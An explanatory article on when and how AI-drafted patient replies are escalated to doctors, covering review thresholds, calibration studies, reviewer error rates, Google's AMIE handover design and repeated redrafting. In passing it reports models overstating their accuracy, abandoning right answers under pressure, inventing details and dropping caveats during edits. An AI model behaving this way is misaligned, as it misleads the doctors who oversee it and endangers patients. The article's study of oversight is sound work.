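Experts sometimes make a good draft worse. If they spoil a share *s* of the correct drafts they review, and a spoiled draft does as much harm as any other wrong one, the threshold becomes (c/L + s)/(q + s). When *q* is 0.6, spoiling 1% of correct drafts raises the threshold from 1.7% to 3.3%. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) make a related point in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, which covers software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. Sending a set of cases to a reviewer improves accuracy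 only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on those cases.

They also set different review thresholds for different answers. In their main scenario, missing a warm day is weighted 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should go to review if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "too warm" only if that chance is above 33%. A clinic could similarly set a lower threshold for reviewing "you don't need to be seen" than for "please come in today".

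An escalation rule can catch most errors and still cost more than having no reviewer. One rule that Yu and colleagues tested sent 75% of days to a reviewer and caught 93% of the software's errors, but it cost about twice as much per day as an automatic rule with no reviewer.

### Selective prediction, learning to defer and conformal prediction

Researchers have developed several ways of deciding when a machine should hold back, and they come with different guarantees.

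*Selective prediction* withholds the answers in which the system has least confidence. The clinic gives each draft a score and releases only the drafts that score at least *t*. It then keeps track of two quantities:

coverage = drafts released / all drafts

selective risk = wrong drafts released / drafts released

Raising *t* lowers coverage and, if higher-scoring drafts are less likely to be wrong, lowers the risk too. To get a guarantee, the clinic fixes *t* and has experts judge a random sample of the drafts above it. If they read 180 and find none wrong, the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate among released drafts is below 1.7%. If they find one wrong draft, they need a sample of about 280 to support the same claim. The guarantee applies to released drafts on average, and only for messages like those in the sample. The clinic has to repeat the sampling if the supplier changes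 the model.

Selective prediction takes no account of who receives the withheld cases. *Learning to defer* does. As Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, describe it, developers train a classifier together with a rule that hands cases to a human expert at a cost per case. They need past cases that include both the right answer and the expert's own decision. Training then tries to minimise the average of

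(1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × ([expert wrong] + c)

Here *r* is 1 if the rule hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't, each bracket is 1 when its statement is true and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the penalty for a handover, measured in errors. The best rule hands a case over whenever the model's chance of being wrong exceeds the expert's by more than *c*. Suppose the model has an 8% chance of being wrong about a rare drug interaction and a general practitioner has a 10% chance. Sending her the case would make an error more likely. Sending it to a pharmacist with a 2% chance of being wrong would be worthwhile if *c* is below 0.06.

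With enough data, some forms of this training provably approach the best possible division of work between the model and the expert. But they don't limit the error rate among the answers that the system doesn't send to the expert. Getting enough data is also a serious obstacle for a clinic, which would need a large set of its own doctors' decisions, and a new set when the doctors change.

In some systems the "expert" is another AI model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats passing a task from a small model to a stronger one as a form of deferral. The stronger model may well improve the answer, but no accredited expert has seen it. A clinic that buys a product with "automatic escalation" should ask whether the case reaches a person.

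*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. Take a system that sorts messages into "today", "this week" and "self-care":

1. Doctors label *n* past messages that the developers did not use in training.
2. For each message, the clinic computes how far off the system was, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
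3. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. α is the error rate it is willing to tolerate. With 499 messages and α at 5%, this is the 475th score.
4. For a new message, the system scores each of the three labels in the same way and keeps those at or below the cut-off.
5. If one label is left, the system uses it. If several are left, or none, a doctor decides.

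The set will include the right label at least 95% of the time, however good or bad the model is. As Yu and colleagues note, this depends on *exchangeability*, which means roughly that the new messages come from the same mix as the labelled ones. The guarantee is an average over all messages, so it allows 50 misses in 1,000, and all 50 could be among the messages the system handled alone. If it handled 800 alone, the error rate on those would be 6.25%, which is worse than the 5% the clinic thought it had agreed to. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, so it suits sorting messages better than checking a letter.

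More elaborate methods don't necessarily do better. On the Columbia River, Yu and colleagues compared plain confidence with an estimator that combined six kinds of warning signal. The estimator ranked errors slightly better, but plain confidence cost less, at 0.42 per day against 0.57, where 1 is the cost of one review. Two methods adapted from learning to defer cost 1.05 and 1.31, though these were simplified versions trained on simulated experts. When Yu and colleagues moved the software to ten other river stations, a check for unfamiliar data flagged every case. Sending everything to a reviewer was then the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and unlimited. A clinic that adds a specialty should probably expect to review every draft in it for a while too.

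### Do language models know when they are wrong?

Every threshold requires an estimate of *p*, and the obvious way to get one is to ask the model. A model is *calibrated* if 90% of the answers it rates 90% certain are right.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tried this on 87 open problems in research mathematics. The model put its chance of success at 62% on average but solved only 10%. Still, when a problem it solved was compared with one it didn't, it had given the solved problem the higher chance about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates like these are useless for judging whether a draft is above or below 1.7%, but they can help to decide which drafts to read first.

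On 200 questions more ordinary than open mathematics, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models and finds two better calibrated than a human tester. Several others did worse than a calibrated random baseline, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests an odd, narrow task, guessing an author's age. In five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. As a possible cause, the paper cites the tendency of reward training to make models overconfident, whereas models trained to imitate examples tend to stay calibrated. Small models, which a clinic might run on its own computers for privacy, can be worse still. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes some that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time,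 whether they are right or wrong.

A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be close on average but far off for particular kinds of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then either act on the prediction or escalate. They inferred each model's estimate of its accuracy from how often it escalated. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one group of loan cases and 27 points too high on one group of online comments. Across all models and groups of cases, 66% of the estimates were too high.

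The models also differed in how much risk they would take. Qwen3.5-9B was as likely to act as to escalate when its prediction had a 56% chance of being right, while GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. The clinic's threshold of 1.7% corresponds to a 98.3% chance of being right, so neither model's default would suit it. Telling a model the costs helped when it was also allowed to reason. For example, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. After further training, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes when the researchers gave it an accuracy figure for each case. Without the figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Models can evidently learn to apply a threshold rule if someone else supplies *p*.

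Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use this agreement to estimate the model's internal confidence, and they train models to state confidence that matches it. Without such training, stated and internal confidence often differ, so a model may sound certain about an answer that it would change on the next attempt. Checking for agreement works best for finding guesses, and would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai. It is poor at finding errors that the model has learned, and probably wouldn't have caught the six-hour fast, because a model could easily repeat such common advice every time.

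Asking a model "are you sure?" may make it abandon a right answer. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested five models on maths problems that came with a confident but wrong hint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 99.4% without hints, lost four percentage points. Some models worked out the right answer and then replaced it with the hint. Adding a second model that checked only whether the reasoning supported the conclusion recovered much of the lost accuracy, bringing Llama 3.3 70B from 90.2% back up to 96.6%. But on questions about cause and effect, which are closer to most medical advice, models dropped right answers under pressure at a rate of 30%, compared with 2% in maths. These are older models, and newer ones may resist pressure better. Even so, a self-check that changes the draft has to be tested for the right answers it loses as well as the errors it fixes.

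The most promising signal comes from the numbers a language model computes to represent the text as it writes. Alkiek and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether an answer was correct. On medical exam questions, escalating 8.7% of the answers removed 32% of the wrong ones, nearly four times as many as random selection would have. Checking after the model had answered worked much better than checking beforehand. Given one right and one wrong answer, the later check scored the right one higher 83% of the time, against 63% for the earlier check. So it is worth letting the system finish a draft before deciding whether to escalate it. However, the tests used multiple-choice questions, and the method requires access to a model's internals, which suppliers of commercial models don't usually give. Alkiek and colleagues also cite evidence that such classifiers transfer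 poorly from one set of questions to another.

Whatever score it uses, a clinic should check it against its own messages. Experts judge a batch of past drafts, the clinic groups these by score, and the error rate measured in each group becomes *p*. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) takes a similar approach to content moderation, with a second model that predicts whether the first one's decision is right. It chooses the threshold on examples held back from training, and counts reviewers' time at their hourly rate. Once the system is running, experts give feedback only on the cases they receive. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in its model of the problem. If a group of drafts never goes to a doctor, its error rate could double without anyone noticing. The clinic can avoid this by sending doctors a few randomly chosen drafts from every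 group.

### Advice to see a professional is not an escalation

Many AI replies end with advice to see a doctor. A supplier might count this as a safety measure, and a clinic might be tempted to count it as an escalation.

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, measured how often AI models recommend consulting a professional. They wrote 19 mental health cases in three versions, in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver and the patient, and asked 41 models five questions about each version. Across 35,055 replies, the models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers and 66% of replies to clinicians. These figures are probably too high, because an AI judge coded the replies. On a sample that people also coded, the judge found the recommendation in 85% of replies and the human coders found it in 74%.

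Advice that appears in nearly every reply can't be used to identify the wrong ones. If 95% of the clinic's drafts carried it regardless of quality, it would appear in about 950 of the thousand drafts and in 47 or 48 of the 50 wrong ones. Counted as escalation, it would have a recall of 95% but a precision of only 5%, the same as choosing drafts at random.

More importantly, when a model tells a patient to see a doctor, no doctor receives the case. The wrong advice goes out in the same message, and the patient has to book an appointment herself, which she may not do if the rest of the reply has reassured her. An escalation would hold the draft until a named expert had decided what to do with it. Whether a model recommends a professional also depends on things that have little to do with risk. For the same cases, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended one in 18% of its replies to clinicians and Grok 4.3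 in 95%.

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires clinics to include certain notices when they use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. A clinic can comply fully even if no doctor reviews a wrong reply.

### A day at the clinic

Suppose the clinic combines its fixed list with a threshold and escalates 150 of the day's 1,000 drafts, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones.

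| | Escalated | Sent directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right drafts | 120 | 830 | 950 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The rule escalates 30 of the 50 wrong drafts, a recall of 60%. Only 30 of the 150 drafts it escalates are wrong, a precision of 20%, so a doctor who opens an escalated case will find nothing wrong four times out of five. An escalated draft is four times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. Alkiek and colleagues achieved about the same ratio on exam questions, and real messages may well be harder.

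The doctors correct 21 of the 30 wrong drafts they see and approve the other nine. Another 20 wrong drafts were never escalated, so 29 wrong replies reach patients. In general,

wrong replies that reach patients = wrong drafts × (1 − recall × q)

which here is 50 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). Because recall and *q* multiply each other, the clinic can't make up for a poor rule with excellent doctors. Even if they corrected every wrong draft they saw, 20 would still go out.

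At eight minutes each, the 150 reviews take 20 hours a day. Eight minutes is far longer than the eye surgeons' 28 seconds per draft, but a doctor with an escalated case has to open the record, perhaps ring the patient, and make a decision.

The clinic would do even better if it reviewed more drafts. Of the 850 drafts that went out unread, 2.4% were wrong, and with *q* at 0.7 a review pays for itself when the error rate is above 1.4%. Escalating 150 drafts costs $3,000 in reviews and leaves $58,000 of harm. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $20,000 and leave $30,000 of harm, if the doctors kept correcting 70% of the errors. It would also take 133 hours a day, or about 17 doctors working full time on reviews. The clinic stops at 150 because it doesn't have enough doctors to review more, and whoever approves the rule should know that.

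### When the reviewers are nearly full

Three doctors with eight hours each have 24 hours for the 20 hours of reviews, but some messages still have to wait because they don't arrive evenly. Several come in together after lunch, and the ten minutes a doctor spent with nothing to review that morning can't be used for them. The busier the doctors are, the fewer gaps they have to catch up, so they are still reviewing one bunch of messages when the next arrives.

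The standard formula for one reviewer, with cases that arrive at random and reviews that vary a good deal in length, is

average wait = review time × u/(1 − u)

where *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With eight-minute reviews, the average wait is eight minutes at 50% busy, 32 minutes at 80%, 72 minutes at 90% and more than two and a half hours at 95%. As *u* approaches 100%, the wait grows without limit.

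Cases wait less when several reviewers share one queue, because each case can go to whoever is free first. The clinic's three doctors are busy 83% of the time, and the formula for a shared queue gives an average wait of about 11 minutes. If each doctor spends an hour in meetings and the same 150 cases arrive in the remaining seven hours, the doctors are busy 95% of the time and the average wait is about 51 minutes. These are long-run averages, and any single day can be better or much worse. If one doctor is ill, the other two have 16 hours for 20 hours of work, and about 30 cases are left at the end of the day.

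An escalation rule therefore has to take the queue into account, as Saketos and colleagues argue. Each extra case delays those behind it, which adds to the cost of a review. If that delay costs $30, *c* rises from $20 to $50 and, with *q* at 0.6, the threshold rises from 1.7% to 4.2%. The clinic should decide in advance how far the threshold may move and who may move it, so that nobody raises it on a busy day and forgets to lower it again.

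Some cases can't wait for review, wherever the threshold for escalation is set. A patient with chest pain should immediately get a message that a doctor has approved in advance, telling him to call an ambulance, and his case should go straight to the duty doctor. California law also sets deadlines for insurers, who under SB 1120 have five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

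For the rest, the doctors should start with the drafts where review is likely to prevent the most harm, which need not be those most likely to be wrong. Yu and colleagues show that when reviewers can take only a fixed number of cases, they do best to choose those with the largest expected saving, which in the clinic's terms is *pqL* − *c*. With *q* at 0.6, a medication draft with a 2% chance of doing $20,000 of harm has an expected saving of $220. A draft about a cold with a 20% chance of doing $500 of harm has an expected saving of $40, so it goes second although it is ten times as likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also argues for ranking drafts by what a review can change. In its own test, this did only modestly better than ranking by risk alone, and the advantage depended on assumptions about which errors reviewers can act on.

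When the queue is full, the clinic should hold the drafts, tell each patient when to expect an answer from a person and what to do if they get worse in the meantime, and call in the deputies named in its table. It can also look for unnecessary escalations to remove, for example by having the system ask for a missing fact before it escalates. The worst response is to release drafts automatically after a time limit, because there was already reason to doubt them. Halving the review time clears the queue but is nearly as bad. If the doctors then catch 35% of the errors they see instead of 70%, about 40 wrong replies reach patients instead of 29. If the queue is full most days, the clinic needs more reviewers or has to take on fewer messages.

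## Giving the expert the case and making the check real

The clinic's figures were based on the assumption that doctors correct 70% of the wrong drafts they see. Experiments with doctors and AI drafts suggest the true share can be much lower. That share probably depends in part on what the doctor can see when she decides.

The patient who asks whether she can take ibuprofen has no recent kidney test on record. If Dr Rao sees only the question and a fluent answer, she can check the answer against general medical knowledge, which is the part a language model is most likely to get right. To judge whether the answer suits this patient, she also needs the patient's own words, current medicines and any history of kidney trouble, as well as the reason the system escalated the case. If the system asked the patient anything first, Dr Rao needs to see both the question and the reply.

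### How Google's AMIE passes a case to a doctor

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested one way of handing over a case. They adapted AMIE, a Google AI system that interviews patients by text, to take the history and leave the advice to a doctor. It may ask about symptoms, medicines and family illnesses, but it may not tell the patient what she probably has or what to do about it.

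AMIE starts with broad questions about the complaint and the patient's history. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the conversation, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, and explains that a doctor will see the transcript. A second AI agent screens every message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, trying up to three times. The researchers added this agent because they didn't think instructing the first one was a sufficient safeguard. A model trained to be helpful may still offer a diagnosis when a worried patient asks for one.

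After the interview, a third agent drafts a message to the patient and writes a *SOAP note*, a common format for medical records. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (the next steps). The doctor sees the interview transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on one screen, which the researchers designed with the help of 10 outpatient doctors. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

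With the transcript next to the note, the doctor can check the note against it. In one case AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The conclusion followed from the symptoms in the note, so a doctor who saw only the note would have had little reason to doubt it.

The researchers ran a randomised test with 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give individual advice, and they wrote their own notes and draft messages. More experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing whether AMIE or a person had prepared them, and a separate group of doctors rated the results.

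| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first (rated by AI) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Patient message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Note, edits and decision together rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

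We can't conclude that AMIE takes a better history than a practising doctor. Doctors seldom have to interview patients while withholding advice, and the clinicians had no training in doing so. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a measure of the clinicians' ability.

The results for the reviewing doctors are more useful to a clinic. Independent raters judged that the doctors' edits improved the diagnoses in only four of AMIE's 60 cases and made them worse in 13. They also judged that the doctors had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43% of cases. But the edits tended to improve AMIE's follow-up recommendations, and helped more with notes that people had written.

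Some of this may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. The reviewers had no special training for the task, and they often cut material from AMIE's long notes that the raters may have wanted to keep. Even so, a clinic can't assume that an experienced doctor's changes improve a reply.

A review took a doctor about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. But the consultation time comes from an earlier study, so differences between the two studies could explain part of the saving. In interviews, the reviewers said reading and editing the notes took significant effort. They also wanted options besides sending the message or asking for a follow-up, such as asking the patient a question themselves.

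Google funded the study and employed the researchers, who say that the system still needs testing with its intended users in real clinics. They also describe Mo, a chatbot that the telehealth company Alan already uses with real patients. A general practitioner has to rate each reply within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. This lets a doctor catch an error sooner, but a doctor has to be available whenever a patient is typing. AMIE's cases can wait until a doctor is free, because the patient hasn't received any advice yet.

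### What doctors miss in a draft

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) that tested whether doctors notice mistakes in draft replies. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area each worked through 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

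Each of the four errors got past 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors. epocrates also reports that 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent without edits. If those percentages refer to the 20 doctors who saw each draft, at most nine sent any given draft unedited, while at least 13 left its error in place. At least four doctors must therefore have edited each flawed draft without fixing the error. A clinic that treats edits as evidence of careful checking would have counted those doctors as careful.

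The experiment was small and simulated, and four errors are too few to show how doctors handle errors in general. But the mix of drafts was realistic for a clinic that escalates. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were wrong, close to the 20% of escalated drafts that are wrong in the hypothetical clinic.

Planted errors had a milder effect on the physicians in the Pakistani trial, possibly because they were making their own diagnoses. A doctor who reviews a draft starts from the AI's answer and needs a reason to depart from it.

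Human reviewers did far better with dictated clinical notes, but a reviewer can compare a dictated note with what the doctor said. A draft reply to a patient has no such original, so the reviewer has to work out the right answer herself.

Suppose the clinic's doctors correct 30% of the wrong drafts they see, slightly below the average in Biro's experiment. The system still escalates 30 of the day's 50 wrong drafts, but the doctors now correct nine and approve 21. Those 21 and the 20 that the system never escalated make 41 wrong replies that reach patients, up from 29. The reviews still take 20 hours a day, so doctors now spend over two hours per corrected error instead of 57 minutes.

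A better escalation rule wouldn't make up for this. If the system escalated all 50 wrong drafts, these doctors would still let 35 through, which is worse than the 29 that reach patients with the original rule and better checking. But the reviews are worth having even when doctors catch only 30% of the wrong drafts they see. At $2,000 of harm per wrong reply, nine corrections prevent $18,000 of harm for $3,000 of review time.

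### Careful checking takes up much of the time saved

In Sharma and colleagues' study, eye surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds when they had a draft to edit. They spent an average of 50 seconds on the drafts they changed, so nearly all the saving came from the three-quarters they left alone, which must have taken about 21 seconds each. That is long enough to read 60 words once, but not to look anything up in a patient's record.

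The time savings in live use look small. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, New York University researchers found that clinicians who used a draft replied about 20 seconds faster, and that reviewing and editing might offset the gain. If 20 seconds is 7% of the total, a reply takes nearly five minutes.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City, who used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. Changing the AI's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. A clinic could avoid some of this extra reading by identifying which messages need a reply before the software drafts one.

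Software can draft the clinical note for a 15-minute appointment in about a minute, but *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed four and a half minutes on average to edit each one.

A hospital that buys a drafting system mainly to save time should be careful about measuring success by how many messages doctors get through, because the doctors it praises will probably be those who edit the drafts least.

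### Missing questions and missing warnings

Lawyers have learned to look up every case an AI system cites, and a clinic can do the same with drug doses and guidelines. These checks cover only what is in the draft, so they can't reveal a question the system should have asked or a warning it left out. For example, a citation checker may approve every case in a brief that omits the leading decision against the client.

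Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she constantly felt sick. The AI draft said that the medication might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The diet advice could be accurate for that drug, and a reviewer who checked it against a reference book would have found nothing wrong.

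The example comes from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), for which Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a US hospital system. They trained models on most of these, then used an automated judge to compare AI drafts with clinicians' replies to about 700 messages. Small language models without special training or instructions tended to explain what was going on where a clinician would first have found out more. They asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies, and gave a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies.

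Training a model on a hospital's past replies doesn't necessarily help. After Seegmiller and colleagues trained the small models on 144,000 exchanges, only 2% of drafts told patients what to do if things got worse, compared with 18% before training and 22% of the clinicians' own replies. This may be because busy clinicians often leave such warnings out and the models learned to do the same. A simpler change worked better for questions about symptoms. The share of drafts that included them rose from 2% to 26% when the researchers' instructions described eight kinds of content a good reply might include.

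Clinicians also disagree about what a reply should contain. Some told the researchers that advice for every contingency burdens patients more than it helps them. By the automated judge's measure, using one clinician's reply as the draft for another would reduce editing by only 24%, and the best AI drafts would reduce it by 26%. Many edits therefore reflect preference, and a short reply isn't necessarily unsafe.

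A reviewer who reads a draft from top to bottom is more likely to cut than to add. When the eye surgeons edited drafts directly, they made 39 deletions and only 14 additions. The clinic can list, for each type of message, what a reply must ask or warn about. For ibuprofen, the list might include kidney disease, stomach ulcers, blood thinners and pregnancy. Dr Rao can then check the draft for each item, which is easier than noticing unprompted that one is missing. She should help to write the list, because someone has to decide which warnings are essential and which are a matter of taste.

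### Caveats lost in redrafting

A warning in the first version can also disappear later. Suppose a surgeon approves this advice for cataract patients: "Don't eat for two hours before the operation. If you use insulin, ring us before you change your meals. If we have told you that you will be asleep for the operation, follow the longer fast in your letter."

A manager asks the AI system for a shorter version, and it writes, "Don't eat for two hours before the operation. If you use insulin or have had other instructions, ring us." Someone else asks for a friendlier tone, and the system writes, "You can have a light breakfast up to two hours before your operation. Any questions, just ring!"

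The last version is right for most patients, but it could harm someone who uses insulin or will have a general anaesthetic. Neither redraft added a false statement, each looks like a small change, and the surgeon's name may still be at the bottom.

If each redraft has an independent 5% chance of dropping a particular caveat, the caveat has a 23% chance of being gone after five redrafts. The system can't restore it if it works only from the latest version.

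In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage repeated editing can do. They gave 19 language models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and computer code, and asked for a change and then its reversal. For example, a model would split a ledger into files by type of expense and then merge them again in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference was the model's error. The researchers repeated this with different changes until the model had made 20 edits.

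The three best models preserved 94% to 97% of the content after the first two edits, but had lost about a quarter of it on average after 20. Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 edits was about half. Most of the damage came from a few severe failures, in which a model lost at least 10 percentage points in a single round trip. The best models were more likely to garble content than to delete it, and a changed number in an otherwise intact paragraph is harder to notice than a missing paragraph.

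These results don't translate directly into a risk for a letter to a patient, because the experiment didn't measure lost caveats or test professional advice, and few people would redraft a letter 20 times. A typical reply to a patient is also much shorter than any of the test documents, and length matters. GPT 5.4, one of the best models, kept 91% of the shortest documents after 20 edits and 60% of the longest. A long legal brief or an engineering report is closer to the test documents. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better, since OpenAI's models went from 15% to 72% on this test in 16 months.

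Two of the results still matter for anyone who approves redrafted documents. Severe failures are rare but large, so a reviewer can look at several good redrafts and wrongly conclude that the next one needs no check. A second AI model may not help much in spotting the damage. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to judge how similar two documents were, its judgements agreed only moderately with their detailed comparison.

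The clinic can reduce the risk by making each new version from the surgeon's approved text instead of from the latest redraft. In the example with a 5% chance of loss, every version then carries a 5% risk, however many there are. The clinic should also use ordinary software to mark every difference between each version and the approved text. A reviewer who compares the third version only with the second won't see what was lost earlier.

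### Ways to improve the check

The evidence that doctors miss errors is much stronger than the evidence on how to help them catch more of them. Sharma and colleagues suggest several safeguards but did not test most of them, and Vedadi and colleagues tried only one screen design. A clinic that adopts any of these remedies should test whether its own doctors then catch more errors, for instance by planting some.

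**Marking what has changed** is supported by some evidence from use. When the eye surgeons told the AI to revise a draft, it sometimes made the wrong change. One asked it to remove the third sentence and it removed the second. Another asked it to remove everything "from eating onwards", and it also removed two other sentences. The system showed additions in green and deletions in red, which helped the surgeons catch these mistakes quickly. But marked changes don't reveal errors that were in the draft from the start.

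**Putting the source beside each claim** also has indirect support. The doctors who helped design AMIE's screen asked for the transcript, and reviewers were consistently able to correct details that AMIE had made up. The researchers didn't test a screen without the transcript, so we can't tell how much the transcript contributed. Sources should be short. Vedadi and colleagues cite evidence that long explanations can add to the mental effort of using medical AI, and one eye surgeon described the ordinary drafts as "a maze of information". For the ibuprofen question, the date and result of the last kidney test would be more useful to Dr Rao than a link to a 40-page guideline.

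**Judging the case before seeing the draft** makes sense, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. One eye surgeon said the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking". If Dr Rao first reads the message and the record and types one line, such as "no ibuprofen until we have a kidney test", she can compare the draft with her own judgment. At 20 seconds a case, this would add 50 minutes to the clinic's 20 hours of reviews. She shouldn't write the whole reply herself, because that takes longer and the surgeons' answers were harmful more often when they wrote from scratch than when they edited a draft. Her line also won't protect the patient if she drops it as soon as she reads a confidently worded draft that contradicts it, so the system could ask her to explain why she changed her mind.

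**Highlighting doubtful passages** is risky because it relies on the system to identify its own uncertain statements, and it would probably leave a common error such as the six-hour fast unmarked. Reviewers who get used to highlights may also read the rest less carefully. The clinic could start by highlighting things that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as every dose, date and time limit.

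**Limiting the number of reviews per hour** makes careful checking possible but doesn't ensure it. At 28 seconds a draft, a doctor could get through almost 130 an hour. If the clinic allowed each doctor eight an hour, its three doctors could review up to 192 cases in an eight-hour day, which is enough for the usual 150. Some doctors will still approve a draft after ten seconds and do something else until the next one arrives. A limit is most useful for protecting doctors, because it stops a manager from telling them to hurry when the queue is full.

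Sharma and colleagues suggest **requiring a reason** for edits. But if doctors have to justify a change and can approve a draft with one click, approving it is easier. The clinic should ask for a reason in both cases, or only for approvals. It should also ask a specific question, such as "What in the record makes this safe for this patient?", because doctors will soon start typing "OK" in a box labelled only "Reason".

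If the clinic could adopt only two of these, they should probably be short sources beside the draft and one line of judgement before it. Both give the doctor something to check the draft against, and together they add less than an hour a day to the doctors' work. The list of required questions and warnings takes priority over both, because it also improves the drafts that no doctor sees.

### What sign-off certifies

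A button marked "Approve" doesn't tell anyone what the doctor has done. She may have checked the dose against the record, or only made sure that the reply was polite. The clinic should write down what approval means and show it next to the button. For Dr Rao's medication replies it could read:

1. I have read the patient's message and the parts of her record that matter for this answer.
2. I know enough about her to give this advice now.
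3. The doses, dates, warnings and instructions are what I would have told her myself.
4. I have looked for missing questions and warnings as well as false statements.
5. The patient will receive exactly this text.

The second statement is there because a doctor may be asked to approve advice for a patient she has never spoken to. AMIE covered only 64% of the warning symptoms in its interviews. Good clinicians wouldn't ask about all of them either, but the reviewer has to decide whether the ones left out matter in this case. If they do, she can't sign yet, and the system should let her ask the patient a question, pass the case to a colleague or withhold the reply.

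The third statement is stricter than asking whether the draft is acceptable. The eye surgeon who let "one week" stand, when he would have said two, could have signed a statement that the advice was "not completely wrong", but he couldn't honestly have signed this one. It covers the substance of the advice, not its wording, because doctors who rewrite every sentence to suit their own style will have less time to look for errors. If the surgeons in a hospital disagree about one week or two, they should settle it among themselves so that the answer a patient gets doesn't depend on who reviewed the draft.

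The fifth means approval ends when the text changes. If the system translates Dr Rao's reply, shortens it for a text message or makes it friendlier after she has signed, someone qualified has to approve the new version. The simplest way to enforce this is to lock the text when she signs and automatically remove her name if it changes.

Lawyers would need different statements. A solicitor who signs a brief might certify that she has read every judgment it cites, that each one supports the point it is cited for, and that she has searched for contrary decisions. An engineer would have to certify that she had responsible charge of the design.

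When the expert has checked less than this, the statement should be narrower. Dr Ellis doesn't read most of the replies about minor ailments, so her name shouldn't appear under them as if she had. The clinic could write: "Our AI system wrote this reply. A doctor has not read it. Dr Ellis is responsible for how we use the system." Some patients who read that will prefer to wait for a doctor, so the message should tell them how to ask for one.

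## A live test: prescription renewals in Utah

Dr Ellis can put a notice under replies that no doctor has read, but the clinic still has to decide when doctors can safely stop reading them. Utah is testing this question for prescription renewals. In a pilot run by the telehealth company Doctronic, doctors at first check every renewal that an AI system recommends before the pharmacy receives it. Later they are to check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually to check only a sample.

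### What the AI may renew

Utah has a *regulatory sandbox*, under which the state can agree not to enforce certain laws against a company while it tests a new technology. The terms for this pilot are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to a year.

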